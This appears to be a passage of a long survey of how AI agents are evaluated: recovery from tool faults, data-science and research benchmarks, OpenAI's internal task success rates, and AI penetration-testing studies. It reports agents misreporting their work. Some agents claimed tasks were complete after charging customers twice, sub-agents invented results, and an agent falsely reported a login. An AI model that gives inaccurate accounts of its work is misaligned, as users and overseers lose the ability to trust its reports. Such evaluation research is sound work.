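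In the Villanova study, restoring a saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures, but almost none of those runs had changed anything outside the test. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where restoring makes matters worse.

An agent has to send Bob $500. It makes up a reference number, the bank transfers the money, and the agent asks another service for a receipt. The reply is malformed and crashes the agent, so the harness restores it to a copy saved just before the transfer. Bob still has the $500, but the restored agent has no record of the payment, so it pays him again.

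The bank guards against duplicate transfers by ignoring any request whose reference number, called an idempotency key, it has already received. This works if the sender repeats its request exactly, but the restored agent writes a new request with a new number. The bank treats it as a separate transfer, and Bob ends up with $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. Ten trials per condition with one model is a small test, but the result is unsurprising because the restored agent has no record of its first number. A harness could avoid the problem by keeping the number outside the state it restores. None of the 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed guarantees that an outside action happens only once.

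### Separating recovery from competence

Suppose a fault lowers Agent A's success rate from 80% to 40% and Agent B's from 50% to 45%. Agent A's recovery ratio is then 0.5 and Agent B's is 0.9. Like Princeton's fault robustness, this ratio measures how much of its success rate an agent keeps when the fault occurs, but not how many tasks it completes.

Which agent is more useful depends on how common the fault is. If it occurs in a share f of tasks, Agent A completes 80 − 40f percent of them and Agent B completes 50 − 5f percent. Agent A is therefore the better choice unless more than about 86% of tasks contain the fault. Faults could be that common in long tasks. If 2% of tool calls fail, about 86% of tasks with 97 calls will contain at least one failure. Many will contain several, which would lower both agents' success further.

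Dividing one average by the other can also overstate how well an agent copes with a fault, because some of its successes with the fault may be on tasks that it failed without it. If only 40 of Agent B's 45 successes with the fault were on tasks that it also completed without it, the agent kept 40 of its original 50 successes, which is 80% rather than 90%. Researchers can correct for this by running every task with and without the fault and counting only the tasks that the agent completed without it.

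The paired ratio should be compared with how often the agent repeats a success when there is no fault, rather than with a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra repeated a success on the same ShellBench task only 86% of the time without a fault, so a paired ratio of 0.86 there would mean that the fault had done no harm.

### UndoBench and the lost confirmation

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran such pairs on 12 business workflows, including a subscription renewal, a wire transfer and an urgent call to an engineer. In the main experiment, the service carries out the agent's action but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent sees only an error. Programs then check the final state and a log of every action that took effect. A run counts as recovered only if each required action happened exactly once.

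The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, in two harnesses with three recovery methods: retrying up to three times, adding idempotency keys to requests, and keeping a local journal of attempted actions. With 20 repetitions, this made 2,880 pairs, each with one run without the fault and one with it. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault and 39.0% with it. They recovered in 46.7% of the pairs where they had succeeded without the fault.

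A later experiment repeated the test with two commercial models. The table gives the results for simple retrying.

| | Two Llama models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the fault | 83.5% | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Recovery, where the agent had succeeded without it | 42.8% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Runs with a duplicated action | 53.3% | 65.6% | 51.3% |

The outcome depended heavily on the service. In five of the 12 workflows, the service had no protection against repeats, and the Llama agents duplicated the action in all 400 runs when they simply retried. Adding keys raised recovery by only 10.7 points (confidence interval 0 to 24) because just three services recognised them. When the researchers made every service recognise keys, Gemini and GLM recovered 97.2% of the time and duplicated nothing.

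Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. With the commercial models, simple retrying recovered 78.4% of runs when the fault came before the action took effect and 21.5% when it came afterwards. On four workflows where the fault could interrupt an action halfway, retrying recovered none of 310 runs. A single recovery rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports when the fault occurred.

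These results are better evidence about retry rules than about agents' judgment, because the harness retried automatically. In the main experiment, the action had always gone through, so even a method that never retried would score perfectly. A fourth method, added later, checked whether the action had taken effect and didn't retry when it couldn't tell. It recovered every time on the services it couldn't inspect, but it would have skipped necessary work if the request had been lost.

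The workflows were also short, averaging 1.5 tool calls without the fault and 2.4 with it. Runs with the fault took 29% longer, or 3.8 seconds instead of 2.9, and used about 1% more input text. Attempting to recover therefore added little time or input text, but it did result in the second charge to the customer.

### When the model decides whether to retry

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) left the decision to the model and included matched cases in which the request had never gone through. It covers 25,930 runs with nine models and four harnesses, three of them commercial or public and one minimal. Agents worked with simulated services for billing, email, social media, tickets, data and software releases, and a program counted every action that took effect.

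| What happened to the request | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It was still in transit when the agent saw a timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| It arrived twice, and the agent saw a success message | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled a lost reply well because they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. The same check fails if the request is still in transit. When making a payment, for example, the agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and sends a second request, and then both arrive. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this unless the delay has a known limit, because the agent can't tell a delayed request from a lost one, which it would have to resend to finish the task.

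Waiting helps if the delay is short and predictable. When requests always arrived after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged up to two hours, a harness that waited an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. When every service supported keys and the harness attached them, 94% of runs were right and the average run took a minute and a half.

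Agents used keys when they were available. Across four models, making keys available everywhere cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% with no other change. The 432 retries that reused the original key caused no duplicates, but both retries with a new key did. An agent that remembers its first attempt will therefore usually reuse the key, unlike the restored agent that paid Bob twice. However, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports that one interface for agents' purchases makes the key optional, and that repeating a request without it can repeat the payment.

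With simple retrying, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 65.6% of UndoBench runs, but in Li's test it duplicated only 14% of actions after lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches. Automatic retrying probably explains much of the difference. When Li added it below the model, Gemini's duplicate rate across all the faults tested rose from 26% to 49%. The tasks also differ, and Li explicitly told agents to do everything exactly once, which reduced duplicates.

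The choice of harness, by contrast, barely affected duplicates when none of this was added. However, Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per run, while the minimal harness used 12,000.

Agents also duplicated fewer actions on services where they could not look up the current state (13%) than on services where they could (28%). When they had no way to check, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which is optimistic, but the result suggests that a check that can miss a delayed request is worse than having no check.

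In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, so some of those reports may have been fair, but the rest would have given a manager no reason to check for duplicates.

### AgentRewind and MettleBench

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MettleBench to study how agents damage their own work over a long run, which neither of those tests covers. Its 82 engineering tasks come from five existing benchmarks and were rewritten so that each task has 5 to 12 related requirements. In one task, an agent has to repair a tool that scans for leaked passwords, recover colleagues' lost work, and then remove the passwords from a project's history. If it removes the passwords first, it permanently deletes the lost work.

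When the agent submits its work, a program checks the requirements in order and describes the first unmet one. The agent can resubmit until it meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The researchers don't inject any faults.

AgentRewind saves the agent's memory and files before every decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both, and carry back a note about what went wrong. The researchers compared this with continuing from the current state, restarting the task with notes, and using a safety reviewer (a second model that blocks actions it considers unsafe). The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

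| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with a safety reviewer | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's lead over restarting is statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. One run shows why rewinding can beat both continuing and restarting. The agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately broken files untouched. It repaired the library, then used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. Agents that continued could not recreate the originals exactly. Agents that restarted got the files back but lost the repairs, and failed in 26 attempts. AgentRewind returned to the point before the agent began the catalogue, kept the repairs and finished the task.

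These completion rates reflect both competence and recovery, because an agent that makes no mistakes needs no recovery. A separate experiment comes closer to isolating recovery. The researchers took 50 runs that had failed under "Continue", copied each one's memory and files, and let GPT-5.4 try again from the same point. It completed 4 of the 50 tasks by continuing and 15 with AgentRewind.

Partial restoration did badly. When AgentRewind restored the agent's memory but left the files as they were, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of tasks, fewer than when it continued without rewinding. The agent presumably believed the files were still in their earlier state. Restoring the files but not the memory gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

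The tasks favour rewinding because many involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which wasn't built to test rewinding, agents completed 83.1% of tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% when they continued without rewinding. The difference is about four of the 89 tasks and could easily be chance.

Zhuang and colleagues neither report nor limit the time, tokens or money used, so buyers can't tell whether the extra successes justify the extra work. AgentRewind also restores only files in the agent's workspace. It can't reverse a payment or recall an email, so it would not have helped with Bob's $500.

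### Faults that look like success

The MettleBench checker and timeouts both signal that something is wrong. Agents coped well with signaled faults in Princeton's test, which had a 20% chance of tool failure, but other faults occur without any signal.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to explicit errors and silent faults. Six models attempted 24 tasks with several steps each, and in most runs a single tool call went wrong. The explicit errors included timeouts and missing tools. The silent fault was a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a silent fault.

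The agents also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong. Corrected for these false alarms, and assuming they are equally common in every run, the detection rates were about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for silent ones. Telling agents to check each result made no measurable difference. The models tested, which include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were not the strongest of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

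Silent faults did not clearly reduce recovery in this test. Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the services end in the same state as in a run without the fault. The silent fault changed only what the agent read, so an agent could give its user a wrong number and still count as recovered.

| Test | Announced faults | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | Lost confirmations and other errors, one per run | None |
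| Li | Timeouts, server errors, renamed fields | A request that arrives twice |
| Zhuang and colleagues | None injected, but the checker describes the first unmet requirement | The agent's own mistakes, until it submits |
| Kraishan | Timeouts, missing tools, renamed parameters | Wrong values in the right format |

Kraishan also lists two earlier tests with silent faults. One gave models a faulty calculator, and the other, ToolMaze, found that recovery fell most when the fault was silent.

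Silent failures also occur without anyone planting them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 agent runs on security-focused programming tasks, where code could pass its tests and still be insecure. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured them in 15 real online services. In its tests, an unprotected agent gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time, and attaching warnings to suspicious results barely helped.

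*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents typically accept faulty data the first time they see it, before any retry, and that the type of fault matters more than the model. It also reports more success with a second model that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual output and told the agent what to correct. A specific instruction may work where a general warning doesn't, but the two studies used different faults and tasks. The monitor also needs some sign of the error in the tools' output. The outdated note in the refund example would not provide one by itself.

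## Agents in data science and machine-learning research

Mistakes in data analysis are easy to miss, because code that combines the wrong rows usually runs without an error. An agent is more likely to notice such a mistake if it receives scores on its work along the way. Machine-learning competitions provide that feedback, but it isn't available for most business and research questions.

### From a question to a wrong number

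Suppose the manager who wanted the refund memo now asks an agent to predict which new orders customers will return. The agent first has to match refunds to orders. In the earlier example, a bad join counted some refunds several times, but a join can also lose refunds. If 12% of the refunded money went to people who bought as guests and have no customer number, a join on customer number will miss all of it. The refund total will be 12% too low, with no error message, and the agent will train its model on data in which guests never return anything.

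To estimate how well the model will do on new orders, the agent sets some old orders aside as test data and trains on the rest. This works only if the model's inputs don't reveal the answers. If the table has a column for the latest parcel scan, that column will read "returned to warehouse" for many refunded orders. The model will then look almost perfect on the test data but be useless on an order that hasn't shipped yet.

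Test data can also leak gradually, through repeated use. Suppose the agent tries 100 versions of its model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 orders. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors in the scores are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 83% on average, and the agent will report an improvement of three points when there was none. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.

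The choice of metric matters too. If customers return only 5% of orders, a model that always predicts "no return" is 95% accurate but useless.

An experiment that finds no effect is also easy to misread. Suppose a new courier has raised the refund rate from 5% to 7%, and the agent compares 200 orders from each courier. It would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. If it found none and reported that the courier makes no difference, the manager would have no reason to doubt the report.

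### Competitions with a hidden test score

MLE-bench, the standard test of agents in machine learning, consists of 75 past competitions from the contest site Kaggle. The agent gets a description of the task, the data and the metric, and normally has 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU) to produce predictions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that the benchmark splits each competition's original training data into a new training set and a private test set. A program scores the predictions on the private set and awards a medal if the score meets the original competition's threshold.

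An agent can hold back part of its training data, score itself on that part, change the code and try again until time runs out. The private test then shows how much of the improvement was real, because a version that scored best of 100 by luck is unlikely to be as lucky on new data. The private test would not expose the parcel-scan mistake, though, if the same column appeared in both the training data and the test data.

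Scores have risen a lot. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), the reference agent, AIDE running on OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. Later systems reached 50.7%, 56.4%, 64.9% and 65.3%, the last two in half the usual time. The gap between those two is about a third of one competition, which is too small to show which is better.

Larger gaps can also be hard to interpret, because the systems often ran under different conditions. ML-Master 2.0, which scored 56.4%, had two GPUs. Its developers explain in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) that they took their rivals' scores from published results because rerunning the full benchmark would have cost too much. *Praxist* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which every system ran on the same machines and any missing result counted as no medal. But each system went through the 75 competitions only once, so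 the results don't measure how much a medal rate varies between runs.

*EurekAgent* (2026) reports the most impressive figure, a medal rate of 85.71%, but it has the smallest sample, with six medals in seven selected competitions and one run each. Even if those seven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to almost 100%.

The harness also affects results here. *MLExpert* (2026) tested the model Nex-N2.5-mini on the 22 competitions in the benchmark's easiest tier. The model won medals in 47.0% of them with the project's own harness and 36.4% with Claude Code. In ShellBench, the harnesses' average scores differed by only about two points. A harness may matter more when the agent has hours to organise its own experiments, but results from one model on 22 competitions can't establish that.

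*MLE-World* (2026) shows that medals are also a crude measure of reliability. In its tests, several agents each made 51 attempts, three per competition. AIDE won gold in six attempts and a variant called Fusion in three. But Fusion produced a valid set of predictions 49 times, compared with 40 for AIDE, and its average rank among the human entries was 10.4 percentile points higher, so someone who needs a usable model every time would prefer it.

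Some medal thresholds are almost arbitrary. In a competition to find cacti in aerial photographs, 150 human teams scored a perfect 1.0, so an agent needs 1.0 to win gold. A score of 0.99996 is at about the 88th percentile but earns no medal. Also, no agent won a medal in nine of the 17 competitions in *MLE-World*, so medal rates can't measure progress on those. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on percentiles.

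### Analysis without a score

No leaderboard covers work like the refund memo, and the closest benchmark is *DABstep* (2025). Its questions require several steps of analysis that combine tables of financial data with written documentation. A program compares the agent's final answer with a hidden key. While working, the agent can see whether its code runs, but not whether the resulting number is right.

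| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 6.1% |

These scores date from early 2025, and newer models have replaced all four, so they don't show how often an agent would get a hard question right today. Comparing the easy and hard columns is more useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better than o4-mini on easy questions but got only about a third as many hard ones right, so a manager who tested both on simple requests would have learned little about which to trust with a difficult one.

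Compounding errors could account for a drop of this size. If a hard question were a series of easy ones, and any single mistake made the final answer wrong, o4-mini's two scores would imply about seven easy questions per hard one (0.764^7 ≈ 0.15). But the hard questions may also contain rules that the models consistently misread, in which case this calculation would not apply. A score based on the final answer doesn't show whether a model joined the data incorrectly or misread a rule. Most of the models also had a limit of ten steps per question, which may have cut some attempts short.

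### Two unpublished research questions

In research, an agent also has to decide what to test and when the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a type of model that makes predictions from tables receives data that differ from its usual data.

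For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and full access to the web to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for NeurIPS, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave its personas paper a 2 and its tables paper a 1.

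The agents solved every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. One of them worked out that four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators, and nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

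The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of evidence and the conclusions drawn from it. The tables agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left before its deadline. It relied mostly on real datasets that it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference from a few failed attempts "a huge leap".

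The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, thought that the training data was small and poorly justified and that the agent had hand-picked the main personality traits. Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow. Both papers would have been rejected without review anyway, because they exceeded the page limit the agents had been told to follow.

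The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the human reviewers' objections, including the one about the hand-picked traits. One AI reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Similarly, when agents in the Villanova study replanned, they changed their next step but kept the assumption that had caused the error.

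The agents handled smaller errors much better. Agents working under the main agent misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. In the tables project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to overturn the paper's conclusion until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make its paper look better. An agent can check a made-up result against a log or a data file, but the files contained nothing that would show it had given up on an idea too soon.

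### What two rejections can show

The median forecast made beforehand by Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would be rejected 49% of the time (0.7²), so the two rejections are little evidence against the forecast. Two failures in two attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as high as 78%.

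The records of the runs are more informative than the verdicts. The research team spent over a hundred hours analysing these records, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The same weaknesses appeared in both main runs and in two earlier trial runs. They mostly reappeared when the team gave the tables question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, so it is less likely that OpenClaw or Opus caused them. But the five runs covered only two questions.

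The Opus agents and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the Codex run, both failed to plan around their budgets. The Opus agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. A company would need different safeguards against each failure.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Several leaders of the study are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design and their reading of the logs. Bias seems unlikely to account for scores as low as 1 and 2, especially as the AI reviewers also found serious problems, but it could more easily have affected which failures the team noticed and how it explained them. The collaborators disagreed about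 whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment.

The experiment didn't give human researchers the same six days, so it can't show whether they would have done better. The task also gave the agents no safe way to stop without submitting a paper, although an honest report that the question was still open might have been more useful than a weak negative result.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

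OpenAI has studied far more tasks, all requested by its own researchers. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how often agents completed them on their own.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary so widely by type of work that a single average would be a poor guide for a researcher deciding what to delegate. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

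OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post with the same main title, explains how the company estimated success for an earlier series that ran from January to July. An AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI also grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. According to Naam, it updated the method for November, so the newer figures may differ in some details.

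Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make the reported success rate higher or lower than the true rate. Suppose the classifier labels 40 of 100 sessions successes, 47 failures and 13 uncertain. The reported rate is 40/87, or 46%. The true rate would be 40% if all the uncertain sessions had failed and 53% if they had all succeeded.

Errors by the classifier matter most when success is rare. Suppose it mislabels 10% of failures as successes and 10% of successes as failures. If the true success rate is p, the reported rate is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). A reported 46% would mean a true rate of 45%, but a reported 13% would mean only about 4%. These error rates are invented, but there is a real risk of counting failures as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take a person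 substantial effort to correct.

OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, an agent that succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving software for running models would have an overall success rate of 30% if 10 of every 100 requests were for monitoring and the rest were for that software. If researchers learned what the agent is good at and raised the number of monitoring requests to 40, the overall rate would climb to 47% even though the agent hadn't improved.

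Between January and August, researchers used agents much more for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. This shift may have raised the overall success rate. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, since a three-hour monitoring task can be much easier for an agent than three hours of programming. Researchers may also have learned to write clearer requests, which would raise the rate within each kind of work.

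But the September post also reports that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate. The models improved considerably between March and October. Better agents probably explain much of the increase, but the published averages can't show how much.

OpenAI could remove the effect of the changing mix of tasks by multiplying the October success rate for each kind of work by its share of tasks in March, then adding the results. A better test would be to give the October agents a sample of the March requests, with the files restored to their state at the time, so that both sets of agents get the same tasks in the same words.

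Even on the October figures, the agents are far from dependable enough to delegate work to. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, compared with several hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tidier tasks. He had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

### Counting interventions

OpenAI's September post also reports that, over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Suppose agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, 32 of them with help. They would have managed between 28 and 60 alone, depending on how much of the help was necessary. The count of interventions can't narrow that range, because researchers sometimes interrupt an agent that would have corrected itself.

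Interventions also differ greatly in how much they help. Kirgis and colleagues documented three kinds in their main experiment: fixing the OpenClaw bug, extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking the agents to make their papers more readable. None of these told an agent what to investigate. Telling an agent just once that its tests were too small might have changed the outcome more than all three. The bug fix also reset the agent's session automatically whenever the fault recurred, which happened 14 times in one run and five in the other. A count of human interventions would miss those resets.

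A falling number of interventions can simply mean that people are paying less attention. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, which leaves less time to watch each one. Some runs will then fail because nobody corrected the agent in time, while others will avoid an unnecessary interruption and count as unaided successes. The number of interventions during a run can also be zero even if a researcher repairs the result afterwards.

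A log of human interventions would be more useful if it recorded what the person did or said, why, and how many minutes it took, including any repairs afterwards. The Fugu beta's claim of "little to no human intervention" in data science included none of these details. To measure how much an intervention helped, evaluators could save the agent's memory and files just before it, run several copies from that point without the help, and count how many still succeed.

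## Agents in security assessment

An agent looking for security weaknesses gets clearer feedback than one doing open-ended research, because an attempt to break into a system usually either works or doesn't. Breaking in is only part of the work, though. In a penetration test, the owner of a network authorises somebody to attack it and expects a report on its weaknesses. For the report to be worth paying for, the tester has to:

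- find real weaknesses, including the serious ones;
- report few false ones, since somebody has to investigate each of them;
- cover enough of the network that finding nothing in a system means something;
- supply evidence, with steps that the owner's staff can repeat;
- take no action outside the agreed scope, and none that damages systems people rely on.

Most tests of agents measure only part of what a security assessment requires. An agent that takes over a simulated network has found one way in, which doesn't show that it would have found the others or kept false alarms out of its report.

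### ARTEMIS and ten professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten security professionals and several agents test the same network of about 8,000 machines at a university's computer science department. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work at least ten hours.

The researchers built their own harness, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to any number of helper agents. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated the supervisor's role among five models and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the helper. Both ran for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten hours of each run.

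A valid finding earned from 1 point (informational) to 8 (critical) for severity, plus points for complexity. The complexity score was D + E for a tester who exploited the weakness and D − 0.2E for one who only confirmed that it existed, where D is how hard the weakness was to detect and E is how hard it was to exploit. A critical weakness with D = 2 and E = 5 was therefore worth 15 points if exploited and 9 if only confirmed. Testers lost no points for false reports.

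| Tester | Valid submissions | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 of 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second person | 8 of 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third person | 13 of 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

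The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The scoring rule gives difficult exploits more weight than a client might. ARTEMIS would still be second if scored on severity alone, though behind a different person, and third if ranked by the number of valid findings.

ARTEMIS did much worse than the human testers at avoiding false reports. Of the 71 human submissions, 69 were valid, and eight of the ten people submitted nothing false or duplicated. Each version of ARTEMIS made 11 submissions, of which 82% were valid for the better version and 55% for the GPT-5 version, even though ARTEMIS had tried to reproduce every finding before submitting it. Eleven submissions are too few to estimate either share precisely. If each submission were an independent trial, the 95% intervals would be 48% to 98% and 23% to 83%.

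In one case, ARTEMIS falsely reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

GPT-5's results depended heavily on the harness. It outscored five of the ten people when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex, and none in CyAgent, an earlier research harness. On Cybench, a set of self-contained security puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. This gives some support to the idea that harnesses matter more on long tasks. On the live network, Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, while ARTEMIS kept summarising its progress and starting new sessions. But each combination of model and harness ran on the network only once,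 so luck could explain part of the difference, and the study doesn't measure how consistent any of them is.

### Cost and coverage

ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour with GPT-5 and $59 an hour with several models. Lin and colleagues compare the $18 figure with the $60 an hour that an average American penetration tester earns. But five of the GPT-5 version's eleven submissions were useless, and the version with several models, which came second, cost about as much as a human tester.

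At these rates, ten hours of testing cost about $30 per valid finding for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the other version and $87 for the average professional. The agents' figures exclude supervision, although a member of the research team watched every run from start to finish. Paying someone $40 an hour to do that would more than triple the cost of the GPT-5 version.

Nobody knows how many weaknesses the network contained, so the study can't directly measure what share of them the testers found. The ten people together found 49 different weaknesses, most of which appeared in only one or two people's reports. With so little overlap, there were probably many more that nobody found. No tester, human or AI, found more than 13, so an owner who hired only one of them would have learned about a minority of the problems.

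Eight of the ten people found a flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS struggled with the interface, searched online for known problems with the software, and submitted some minor misconfigurations instead. Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS with an old server whose management page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the server, but none of the people did.

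The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses that it had missed, and it found all four at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. That is plausible, but the agent had only one attempt at each level of hint and the results are erratic. According to the paper's table, it missed the Windows flaw with the strongest hint and found it when told only which machine to look at. (The text gives a different account.)

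Conditions were also easier than in a real attack, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study, so its success rates are out of date, but its method of scoring findings is still current.

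### What ten runs can establish

A live network changes as people find and fix its weaknesses, so researchers can't easily repeat a test on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses simulated networks instead. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that ends in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

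In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the task, in three of ten runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. A later version of the model finished six of ten runs, which no rival matched at the time. GPT-5.5 finished three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier relayed a figure of two.

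For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. For six successes in ten, the interval is 26% to 88%.

The two intervals overlap widely, so ten runs of each version are too few to show that the later one was more reliable. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, one version would have at least three more successes than the other about 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the later version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten runs.

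Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do the task and to rule out extreme success rates. Three successes in ten would be very unlikely if the model's true success rate were 2% or 90%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 100 runs, each using up to 100 million tokens. A larger token budget would probably have raised the success rate, so each figure applies to a particular budget.

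Whether three successes in ten runs is good enough depends on how many attempts the user gets. A client who pays for a single assessment has a 30% chance of success (pass@1). An attacker who can try five times needs only one success, and the chance of that, estimated from these runs, is 92% (pass@5).

### A harder network, solved every time

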